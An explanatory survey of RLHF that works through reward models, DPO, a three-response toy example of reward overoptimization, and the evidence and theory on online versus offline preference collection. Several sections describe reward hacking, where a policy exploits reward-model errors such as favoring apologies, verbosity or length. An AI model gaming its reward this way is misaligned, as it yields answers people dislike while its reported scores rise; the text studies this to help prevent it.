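# Online exploration and repeated collection of human preferences as remedies for gaps in reward-model coverage

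## Preference data, reward models and the coverage gap

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It usually follows pretraining on a very large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers that people wrote. Raters then compare pairs of the model's answers, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and an optimization procedure shifts the language model toward answers with high predicted scores. This pipeline became standard with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts that raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model aligned this way to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

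A reward model learns from answers that raters have labeled, but optimizing a language model against it produces different answers. The reward model can be accurate on the answers raters saw and badly wrong on the new ones. One proposed remedy is to keep collecting comparisons of the latest model's outputs, and to steer that model toward answers whose labels would be most informative. How well this works depends on whether good answers can be found at all, whether the pretrained model can produce them, whether raters judge them correctly, and who pays for the labels.

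### Comparisons and the reward model

Researchers treat the language model as a *policy*, a rule $\pi$ that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, or base model, is the model from which preference training starts, typically the fine-tuned one. A *comparison* is a label that records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater prefers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer.

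To get from such choices to numbers, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under this formula, raters prefer each of two responses 50% of the time when the rewards are equal. They prefer the one with the higher reward 65% of the time if the difference is 0.6, and 73% if it is 1. So if rewards run from 0 to 1, raters who follow the formula pick the worst response over the best more than a quarter of the time. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that the formula also rules out circular preferences. A rater who prefers answer A to B and B to C cannot, on balance, prefer C to A.

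The *reward model* $\hat r$ is usually a pretrained language model with a new last layer that outputs one number. Training picks the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^{w}) - r(x_i, y_i^{l})\big),$$

where $y^w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y^l$ the other one. Comparisons pin down only differences. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the preference probabilities alone, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that it leaves the best policy alone too.

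### From scores to a policy

A policy that simply maximized $\hat r$ would put all its probability on the top-scoring response to each prompt. To prevent this, the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies agree. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference, and a small $\beta$ makes departure cheap. (An average over prompts is implicit here and below.) This objective has an exact solution for any reward function:

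$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response starts with its reference probability and gets a multiplier that grows exponentially with its reward. At $\beta = 0.05$, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a response's odds against any other response by $e^2$, about 7.4. Errors in the reward go through the same multiplier. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses exactly this expression to trace a bias in the labels through the reward model and into the final policy.

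For a real language model nobody can sum over all possible responses to get $Z(x)$, so practitioners approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids that step. Taking logarithms in the solution above and solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, and the policy can be fitted straight to the comparisons by minimizing

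$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^{w} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{w} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i^{l} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{l} \mid x_i)}\right).$$

The reward model has not gone away. It is now implicit in the ratio between the policy and the reference.

The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ on the true objective $J$. This objective uses the raters' real reward $r^*$ instead of the reward model's prediction. When training has many rounds, *regret* also refers to the sum of these shortfalls over the rounds.

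### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and $\beta = 0.05$. Response A is a competent answer that the reference policy gives almost every time. B is a rare bad answer that the reward model scores highest, and C is a rare excellent answer that the reward model underrates.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Predicted reward | Probability after optimizing the prediction | Probability under the best policy |
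|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.998 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | almost 0 |
| C | 0.001 | 1 | 0.2 | almost 0 | 0.75 |

Errors like these occur easily. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, about two comparisons in a thousand include B. A true difference of 0.6 means that B beats A 35% of the time, so B wins both of two comparisons with a probability of about one in eight. With so little evidence on B, its fitted score depends more on chance, and on how the network generalizes from other responses, than on the raters' opinion of B.

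The reward model still looks excellent on the data. Its mean squared error, weighted by how often the reference policy produces each response, is $0.001 \times 1^2 + 0.001 \times 0.8^2$, or about 0.0016. A held-out test set drawn the same way would not reveal the model's errors either, because only about four pairs in a thousand contain B or C.

With the predicted rewards, the closed-form solution multiplies A's reference probability by $e^{12}$ (about 163,000), B's by $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) and C's by $e^{4}$ (about 55). The products are roughly 162,000, 485,000 and 0.05. After normalization, the optimized policy produces B about 75% of the time, A about 25%, and C about once in twelve million samples. Its average true reward is $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$, compared with 0.60 for the reference policy. The best regularized policy produces C about 75% of the time and A about 25%, for an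 average true reward of about 0.90.

An engineer who watched only the predicted reward during this run would see it rise from 0.60 to 0.90, while the true objective falls. The optimized policy and the best policy both incur a penalty of 0.23 for leaving the reference, which puts their true objectives at $-0.08$ and 0.67, respectively. The optimized policy's regret is therefore about 0.75, compared with 0.07 for the untrained model.

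A heavier penalty limits both harmful and beneficial departures. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy trained on the same faulty reward model gives B only 5% of the probability, and the average true reward falls only to 0.57. But the best policy at that $\beta$ also gives C only 5%, and its average reward is 0.62.

DPO offers no escape here. If it fits the same implicit rewards, it arrives at the same policy.

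### Average error and regret

The example works because the average error and the regret weigh the same mistakes differently. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, write the regret of a policy $\hat\pi$ that exactly optimizes $\hat r$ as

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[r^* - \hat r\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\hat r - r^*\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi\big).$$

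One average measures how far the reward model underrates what the best policy would produce, and the other how far it overrates what the learned policy does produce. In the example they are 0.60 and 0.75, and the last term subtracts 0.60. The policy that generated the data appears in neither average. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ also depends on the errors in $\hat r$, because optimization favors high predictions and some predictions are high by mistake. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that a reward model that is accurate on average over the observed comparisons can still lead to large regret, since optimization can concentrate on the region where the model's error is systematic.

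*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference in prediction quality between the training distribution and the optimized policy's distribution. In the example, the squared error is 0.0016 on the training distribution and 0.75 on the optimized policy's distribution.

What connects the two sides is *coverage*, meaning how much probability the data give to the responses that matter. For any non-negative error, the average under a policy $\pi$ is at most the average under the reference multiplied by the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. For the optimized policy that ratio is 749, at response B, so an average error of 0.0016 guarantees only that the error after optimization is below about 1.2. On a scale from 0 to 1 this is no guarantee at all. The same ratio taken for the *optimal* policy is the base-model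 coverage coefficient, and here it is also 749, at response C. (A different quantity, coverability, asks how well the best single distribution could cover a whole class of policies.)

Song and colleagues use ratios of this kind to distinguish the two families of methods. They prove that DPO and related methods, which train on a fixed dataset, need the ratio to be bounded for every policy, whereas fitting a reward model and then optimizing with fresh samples needs this only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. They also warn that the weaker condition may not be much help, because a policy with a modest divergence can still have a ratio that is exponentially large in that divergence. In the example, the divergence is 4.6 nats (units based on natural logarithms).

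More comparisons from the same source would eventually help in the toy problem, where a few thousand more labels would contain a handful of B's, but they are not guaranteed to help in general. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study rewards that are linear in $d$ known features. After $n$ comparisons, the estimation error, weighted by what the data contain, shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. Yet they construct a problem with four responses in which the policy that always picks the top-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expectation, for every $n$ above 1. This is a worst case with no KL penalty, and it doesn't show how often real training runs resemble it.

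### Trained models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human labels would have been too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a simulated rater, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, optimized GPT-3-type policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Varying the KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between gold score and distance from the starting policy. It acted like stopping the run early, although Gao and colleagues caution that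 this result may be sensitive to their training settings. The gold model is only a stand-in for people, and its labels lacked the noise that Bradley–Terry raters would add.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO-type methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. It finds that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also describes how win rates change with distance from the reference model. Correcting for length in the training objective did not eliminate the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

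Responses like Response B occur in practice. In a case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contain apologies. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive and verbose answers that score well but people dislike.

The severity of this problem in practice depends on how well the reward model matches the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, compares benchmark scores with the results of running PPO against the same models. Among reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5, PPO results were about equally good regardless of score, which suggests that a decent reward model matched to the policy is enough to avoid severe failure in a normal training run. When the reward model started from a different base model than the policy, or was trained on different prompts, PPO results dropped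 significantly, and even top-scoring reward models often failed to help.

### Labeling what the new policy produces

One response to thin coverage is to replace the predicted reward with a pessimistic estimate, which is lower wherever the data are sparse. Zhu and colleagues do this, and in their four-response problem the shortfall shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Applied to the three responses above, the method would mark down both B and C and stay with A, at an average reward of 0.60. This avoids the harm from B but gives up the 0.90 from C, because no step in the procedure reveals that C is good.

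The other response is to collect more labels, on the kinds of responses the policy now produces. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) traces reward hacking (high predicted reward without the quality it is meant to measure) to reward models that stay fixed on old data while the policy drifts away from it. In the protocol from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), each round draws a prompt, samples two responses from the current policy, asks a rater which is better, adds the answer to the dataset and computes a new policy from everything collected so far. In the example, the next samples would be mostly B, the response whose score is most wrong.

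## Collecting fresh comparisons from the current model

Once raters compare B with A often enough, B's score cannot stay inflated. Researchers call almost any version of this idea "online", but they also use the word for training runs in which raters see no new answers. Four setups need separate names, because a result about one may not hold for another.

### What "online" can mean

With a *fixed dataset*, raters label every comparison before training starts. DPO trains directly on those pairs, which is called offline training. PPO uses a frozen reward model trained on the same labels to score new responses, which it samples from the current policy at every step. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts this as online too, because its definition requires only that the current policy generate the responses and that some preference function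 (a person, a reward model or another language model) judge them immediately. In the three-response example, PPO would sample B repeatedly, and the frozen model would score it at 1 every time.

*Iterative collection* gathers comparisons in a few large rounds, each on outputs of the latest policy. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic and called it "iterated online RLHF" in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They noted that their use of "online" was unconventional because they trained a new model in each round instead of updating one continuously. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes several well-known methods in a footnote as only partially online because they collect data in batches after each model update.

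*Online collection* reduces each round to one small batch. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the policy answered each of 128 prompts twice, a labeler picked the better answer in each pair, and training took one gradient step before the next batch.

*Deliberate exploration* changes which responses raters see so that uncertain ones get labeled. Engineers can add it to either kind of collection. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) combined it with online updates in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched an offline run that used 200,000. The studies below mostly rely on passive exploration, in which raters label whatever the current policy produces.

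Across these setups, training is *on-policy* when the responses come from the policy as it stands at that training step, and *off-policy* when they come from anything else, including an earlier version of the same policy.

### One round of the loop

A round of collection follows the protocol of Xie and colleagues: sampling responses from the current policy, labeling them, adding the new comparisons to the old ones, and computing a new policy from the full set. With a separate reward model, the last step involves refitting the reward model to all the comparisons and then optimizing the policy against it, with the KL penalty still measured from the reference policy. DPO combines these into a single fit.

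The recipe leaves several choices open, and research groups have made them differently.

Projects differ in the size of each collection round. Bai and colleagues refreshed their models about once a week. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an open-source recipe from Salesforce and the University of Illinois, used three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. Guo and colleagues, who relabeled at every step, saw behavior change visibly after about 2,000 steps, or roughly 256,000 samples. Large rounds suit human raters better, but they give the policy more time to exploit an outdated reward model before the next correction.

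Each round also needs a starting point. Bai and colleagues trained new reward models and new policies every time. Dong and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy and kept the original fine-tuned model only as the reference for the KL penalty. This halved the training time with no loss of performance. If optimization were exact, the starting point would make no difference, because the closed-form solution depends only on the rewards and the reference policy, but gradient training is not exact. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds with a large reward model in place of raters. Restarting from the base policy was robust, while policies started elsewhere often failed to recover.

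Both Bai's group and Dong's kept the old comparisons. This matters in the example because once the policy stops producing B, new comparisons contain no information about B. A reward model refitted to the latest round alone could then overrate B again and lead the policy to produce it again.

The choice of pairs also matters, because two independent samples from a well-trained policy are often nearly the same answer, and a preference between near-duplicates is close to random. Dong and colleagues therefore sampled several responses per prompt, half of them at a higher temperature (a setting that makes sampling more random), ranked them with a reward model and paired the best with the worst. They describe this as best-of-8 against worst-of-8, although they also report generating 16 responses per prompt. In the earlier example, the policy gives B 75% of the time and A 25%, so two independent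 samples include both answers in only 37.5% of cases. Eight samples include both 90% of the time, so pairing the best with the worst gives a useful comparison for most prompts. The best of eight responses is also not unusual for the policy, since the distribution of such responses diverges from the policy's own by less than log 8, about 2.1 nats.

Bai and colleagues worried instead that reinforcement learning, which tends to narrow a policy's outputs, would also narrow the data. They therefore showed crowdworkers several snapshots at once, from different points in training and different rounds.

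### The example after a second round

Suppose raters now label 1,000 pairs from the policy that mostly produces B. About 375 of these pairs compare A with B. The old reward model predicts that raters will choose B in 60% of them, but raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula choose A in about 65%. The refitted model therefore scores B about 0.6 below A, with a standard error of about 0.11. With B's score back near 0, the closed-form solution gives A almost all the probability, and the average true reward rises from 0.15 to 0.60.

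Far fewer labels would do. The policy produces B less than 1% of the time whenever B's predicted reward is below about 0.7. Some 36 comparisons between A and B bring the score under that line about 98 times in 100, and about 100 pairs from the new policy contain that many. Pairs from the reference policy would reach the same number only after about 18,000 labels. (Real raters seldom label 100 pairs for one prompt. In practice the reward model has to carry what it learns about B over to similar responses elsewhere.)

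In general, fresh comparisons correct overestimates. Optimization moves probability toward responses with inflated scores, so the policy samples those responses and raters label them next. In the regret formula from the previous section, the new labels reduce the average of $\hat r - r^*$ under the learned policy. They do little to correct the other average, taken under the best policy, so C, which the new policy produces about once in three million samples, stays unseen and underrated. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the same limit for online preference methods generally, since they depend on what the model generates.

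In this example the second round only repairs the damage from the first, since the untrained reference policy already did as well.

Real policies can also find many responses that the reward model overrates. When raters' comparisons lower the score of one, optimization may move to another, and each round corrects only the errors that the latest policy has exposed. In the simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, but each round also tended to bring smaller gains.

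Self-correction also requires a labeler that does not make the same mistakes as the reward model. If the frozen reward model from the example supplied the labels, B would win every round. The experiments below look similar but differ in whether they meet this requirement.

### Fresh labels from people

Bai and colleagues collected all their comparisons from human crowdworkers, who held open-ended conversations with models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and picked one of two answers at each turn. The researchers had noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and they attributed this to a shortage of data there. As a test, they split the comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half and optimized a policy against only one of them. The two reward models agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for optimization gave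 the policy higher scores than the other did.

Bai and colleagues' first comparison clearly favored the online models, but they acknowledge that it was unfair because the online run had about 20% more data and better training settings. So they ran a controlled test with equal amounts of data. One policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The other learned from about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from models whose answers an early reward model had filtered, and 15,000 from the online rounds. Both policies were trained only for helpfulness, with otherwise identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, although the margin is reported only in a plot of Elo ratings (a scale from chess that turns win rates into scores).

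This is good evidence that data from later policies is more useful per label. It doesn't isolate the effect of the online rounds, because filtered answers made up another third of the mixture. The equal totals also leave out some labels, since the policies that wrote the online answers had learned from earlier comparisons.

Later data was also harder to judge. The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices with 74% accuracy on the early models' answers, 70% on the filtered ones and 67% on the online ones.

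Repeated collection can fail because of what raters are asked to choose. In an earlier stage of the project, many policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The crowdworkers collecting harmlessness data had tried to provoke bad behavior and had picked the *more* harmful answer at each turn, to explore the models' weaknesses. After the first turn, the data therefore never showed what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like, and more comparisons under the same instruction would not have shown it either. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they proposed asking crowdworkers for the best answer in future.

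### Better labels or fresher samples?

Guo and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers with a large language model, Google's PaLM 2-L, which labeled pairs of responses from a much smaller policy at every training step. They compared this with offline training on existing human preference data, and human raters judged the results. IPO and SLiC in the table are alternatives to DPO that also fit the policy directly to comparisons.

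| Task | Method | Raters preferred online | Tie | Raters preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| Summarization | IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Summarization | SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

Offline DPO on the summarization task also overfitted. Its win rate against the starting model dropped sharply around step 3,500, while the online version kept improving.

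However, the online arm had a different labeler as well as fresh samples. When Guo and colleagues used a labeler as small as the policy, an automatic judge preferred online DPO to offline DPO in only 35.8% of summarization comparisons. A medium-sized labeler raised this to 46.7%, and the large one to 82.1%. Human raters saw less of a difference with the smallest labeler, scoring its policy at 3.41 out of 5 and offline DPO at 3.46. On the helpfulness task, a weak labeler did help a larger policy, which won 59.4% of comparisons with offline DPO. So fresh samples don't guarantee a better policy, and much of the margin in the table probably comes from the quality of PaLM 2-L's judgments.

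Dong and colleagues kept the labeler fixed across rounds. They trained a reward model on a broad collection of public preference data and used it to rank responses from a policy built on Llama 3 8B. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a GPT model judges the answers, the length-corrected win rate was 10.2% for the fine-tuned starting model, 22.5% for offline DPO and 31.3% for three rounds of iterative DPO. On the harder Chat-Arena-Hard benchmark, the scores were 5.6, 22.4 and 29.1, in the same order.

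No rater labeled new responses in these rounds, so the gain can't come from correcting the reward model and must come from transferring its judgments to the policy more effectively. The result still depends on the quality of those judgments. With a different public reward model that favored long answers more strongly, the same three rounds reached only 20.7% on AlpacaEval 2, below offline DPO. Dong and colleagues report that the iterative loop amplified the length bias. Penalizing length in the ranking raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 38.1% but lowered the Chat-Arena-Hard score to 22.1.

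### Why offline training lags

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran a controlled test of what sampling contributes in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They relabeled four public preference datasets with an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model that stood in for raters. The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabeled pairs. The online arm first fitted a preference model of the same size to those pairs, then trained the policy on its own samples, using that model to label them. Both arms used the IPO loss.

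The arms therefore began with identical information, and neither received new labels from the golden model during training, so both belong to the fixed-dataset setup described above. The online arm still reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The difference between the arms was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Both arms eventually overoptimized.

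Tang and colleagues then tested rival explanations. One was that the online arm did better because it saw a wider range of responses, which is what they mean by "coverage". They saved every pair from the online run, shuffled the order and trained a new policy on the result. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run step for step. When shuffled, the same responses and labels did little better than the original offline data, except on a dataset from Chatbot Arena, where they came close to the online result. Slight shuffling did no harm. A training loss summed over a dataset has the same minimum in any order, so missing information can't explain the shortfall. The more likely cause is how gradient training moves a limited network when many of the examples are far from what the policy currently produces.

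To test whether poor data explained the weak results of offline training, Tang and colleagues sampled new pairs from the finished online policy, which wrote much better answers, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. This contradicts the standard theory of offline methods, which predicts an improvement over whatever policy generated the data. The researchers suspect the theory fails because it assumes that the data-generating policy gives every possible response some probability, which is not true in practice.

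A third candidate was accuracy. DPO-type methods train the policy to tell good responses from bad, so a more accurate policy might write better. The offline policies picked the preferred response in 60–70% of the dataset's pairs, compared with about half or less for the online policies, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Among the offline runs alone, accuracy and win rate were almost unrelated. This may be because offline training lowered the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones even more, as the training curves show, which improves accuracy without making the good responses more likely.

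The explanation for the online advantage depended on the loss. With a loss that trains only on the winner of each pair, the advantage remained on most datasets, but shuffled online data performed about as well as the online run. The range of responses therefore seems to explain the gap for that loss. There was a similar hint when Tang and colleagues scaled the policies up to 11 billion parameters. The shuffled data caught up with online training on two of three tasks, while the original offline data closed the gap much more slowly. They did not use state-of-the-art models and concede that this might affect their conclusions.

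On-policy sampling itself remained useful. For offline training, a dataset's closeness to the starting policy mattered most. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better than pairs made up entirely of better answers from later stages of the online run. A policy can learn more easily from a comparison when it might have generated one of the two answers.

### Later comparisons

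Newer experiments mostly confirm the advantage but differ on its source. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) found that online training beat offline training at both 8 and 70 billion parameters and for both objectives tested. Its online runs optimized the same reward model that had labeled the offline data, which removes that model's errors from the comparison. The paper notes that online training may not win when only a human-labeled dataset is available, because a new reward model must first be trained. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) also reports a significant lead for online and hybrid methods on chat benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Its own method, which mixes existing data with new samples, beat strong online baselines with, on average, 58% as many newly generated and labeled samples as standard online methods need.

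*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) hypothesizes that off-policy data regularizes the policy poorly, so offline methods use up their KL budget without improving quality. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, gives more of the credit to the separate preference model that iterative DPO introduces, which was a key factor in its lead over offline methods in controlled experiments. Zhang therefore proposes an offline method that first trains such a model and then distills its predicted probabilities into the policy. This fits Tang and colleagues' measurements, in which separate preference models classified pairs more accurately than policies of the same size. But their shuffled dataset was also labeled by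 a separate preference model, and training on it still fell short. A good preference model was not enough in that experiment, and Guo and colleagues' results with the smallest labeler suggest that fresh samples are not always enough either.

More on-policy data does not always help. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites earlier findings that relying on it too heavily can destabilize training and significantly reduce performance. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that the kind of comparisons a policy needs changes in a regular pattern during training, so the right mixture of old and new data would depend on the stage of training.

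## Why sampling from the current model is not exploration

After the second round of labels in the three-response example, B's score is right but C's is still too low. Because of that low score, the current model produces C only about once in three million samples, so raters would have to label about 1.5 million pairs to see it once. Preference training has made C, the best response, about three thousand times rarer than under the reference policy, and the average true reward stays at 0.60 when 0.90 is possible.

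### Errors that hide themselves

The problem predates language models. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) analyzes procedures that sample an option more often when its results so far look good, as a company might when testing several drugs in one trial. A drug with lucky early results gets more patients, whose results pull its average back toward the true value. A drug with unlucky early results gets few further patients, so its average stays too low. As a result, the estimates are too low on average.

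KL-regularized policies are especially sensitive to predicted reward because the odds depend on it exponentially. At β = 0.05, the policy gives C less than 1% of the probability until its predicted reward passes about 0.72, and C becomes as likely as A only at about 0.95. A partial correction, for instance from 0.2 to 0.6, would still leave C at one sample in a thousand. Sampling more responses per prompt doesn't help much, since at a predicted reward of 0.2, eight samples include C for roughly one prompt in 370,000.

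The example treats the three responses as unrelated, but a reward model shares its parameters across all responses and prompts. Labels on similar answers elsewhere could therefore fix the problem by raising C's score before any rater sees C. They could also lower it, and nothing in the loop checks which has happened.

### Two responses and a long wait

Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO, which samples both responses from the current policy, can miss a good response for a very long time. Their Proposition 2.1 concerns a single prompt with two possible responses. For any β between 0 and (log 2)/8, about 0.087, there is a reference policy such that for every number of rounds

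$$T \le \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{8\beta}\right),$$

with constant probability, all the policies $\pi^{(1)}, \dots, \pi^{(T+1)}$ that online DPO produces have a regret of at least 1/8.

In the proof, one response has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 1/2. The reference policy produces the better response with the small probability $\varepsilon = \exp(-1/(8\beta))$. As long as the current policy equals the reference policy, each round yields two copies of the worse response with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. A rater's choice between identical responses carries no information, and the DPO loss on such a pair is log 2 for every policy. The proof assumes that online DPO breaks this tie by keeping the reference policy, so the next round starts from the same policy. Over $1/(2\varepsilon)$ rounds, the probability that the better response never appears is about 37%.

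The reference policy performs poorly. A policy that always gave the better response would gain at least 1/4 in reward over it, because the limit on β guarantees that ε is at most 1/2. That policy would also incur a penalty of $\beta \log(1/\varepsilon) = 1/8$, so the reference policy falls short of it by at least 1/8. For small β the gain is close to 1/2, and the shortfall is close to 3/8.

With one comparison per round, the bound on T is only six rounds at β = 0.05, the value in the running example, but about 260 at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. Halving β squares the exponential, so the guarantee of failure goes from negligible to enormous over a narrow range of β.

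Xie and colleagues note that the same argument applies to iterative and offline DPO. They also distinguish this failure from the shortage of on-policy samples discussed in the previous section, since online DPO fails here even though all its samples are on-policy. An even mix of the two responses would cover every possible policy within a factor of 2, so coverability is at most 2 and the difficulty comes entirely from the reference policy. A learner that broke the tie in favor of the more optimistic policy would try the better response in the next round, and Xie and colleagues base their algorithm, XPO, on that idea.

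The proposition is a worst case, because its reference policy is chosen to suit β, and the better response becomes rarer as β shrinks. In another respect it is milder than the three-response example, because its policy never moves away from the better response. Learning is only delayed until the reference policy produces that response.

### Proofs that greedy sampling works

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups proved results that seem to contradict this. They study *greedy sampling*, which is the loop from the previous section with exact optimization and no bonus for uncertain responses. The sampling is still random, and "greedy" means only that the learner treats its current estimate as correct.

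KL regularization makes learning faster in general. Without it, the worst-case total regret over T rounds grows like $\sqrt{T}$ for any algorithm. With it, the regret of a policy $\hat\pi$ that exactly optimizes an estimated reward equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which shrinks with the square of the estimation error. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) used this to show that learning a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of

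$$\max\!\left(\frac{D^2}{\beta^2},\ \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\right)$$

labels, up to a logarithmic factor, where D is the reference policy's coverage coefficient. A bandit is a problem in which the learner picks one option and sees feedback only on that option; here the options are responses. For a very small ε, coverage becomes a fixed entry cost. The cost can be high, though: with a coefficient of 749, as in the example, and β = 0.05, it is about 220 million labels. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, then proved that total regret need only grow with the logarithm of T. Their algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it inflates the estimated reward of uncertain responses.

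Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, obtained logarithmic regret without the optimism. Their argument rests on a property of the closed-form solution. If predicted rewards lie between 0 and 1, the multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$. The normalizing number $Z(x)$ is an average of such multipliers and lies in the same range. Every policy the learner might compute therefore satisfies

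$$e^{-1/\beta} \le \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le e^{1/\beta}.$$

So no estimate, however wrong, can push a response below a fixed fraction of its reference probability. Some exploration comes free.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, give a short version of the proof, which is easiest to follow when the learner observes noisy rewards directly. The regret of one round is at most 1/β times the squared error of the estimated reward, averaged over the responses of a policy that lies between the learned one and the best one. The estimate fits the past well: its squared errors, summed over all the policies that generated the data, stay below a constant times $\log(NT/\delta)$, where N is the number of candidate reward functions and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. Any two policies that obey the cap differ by a factor of at most $e^{2/\beta}$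 on any response. A small error under past policies therefore implies a small error under the policy that matters, even on responses that the learner has rarely sampled. In round t this error is of order $e^{2/\beta}/t$, and summing over rounds gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\, e^{2/\beta} \log T \,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}\right).$$

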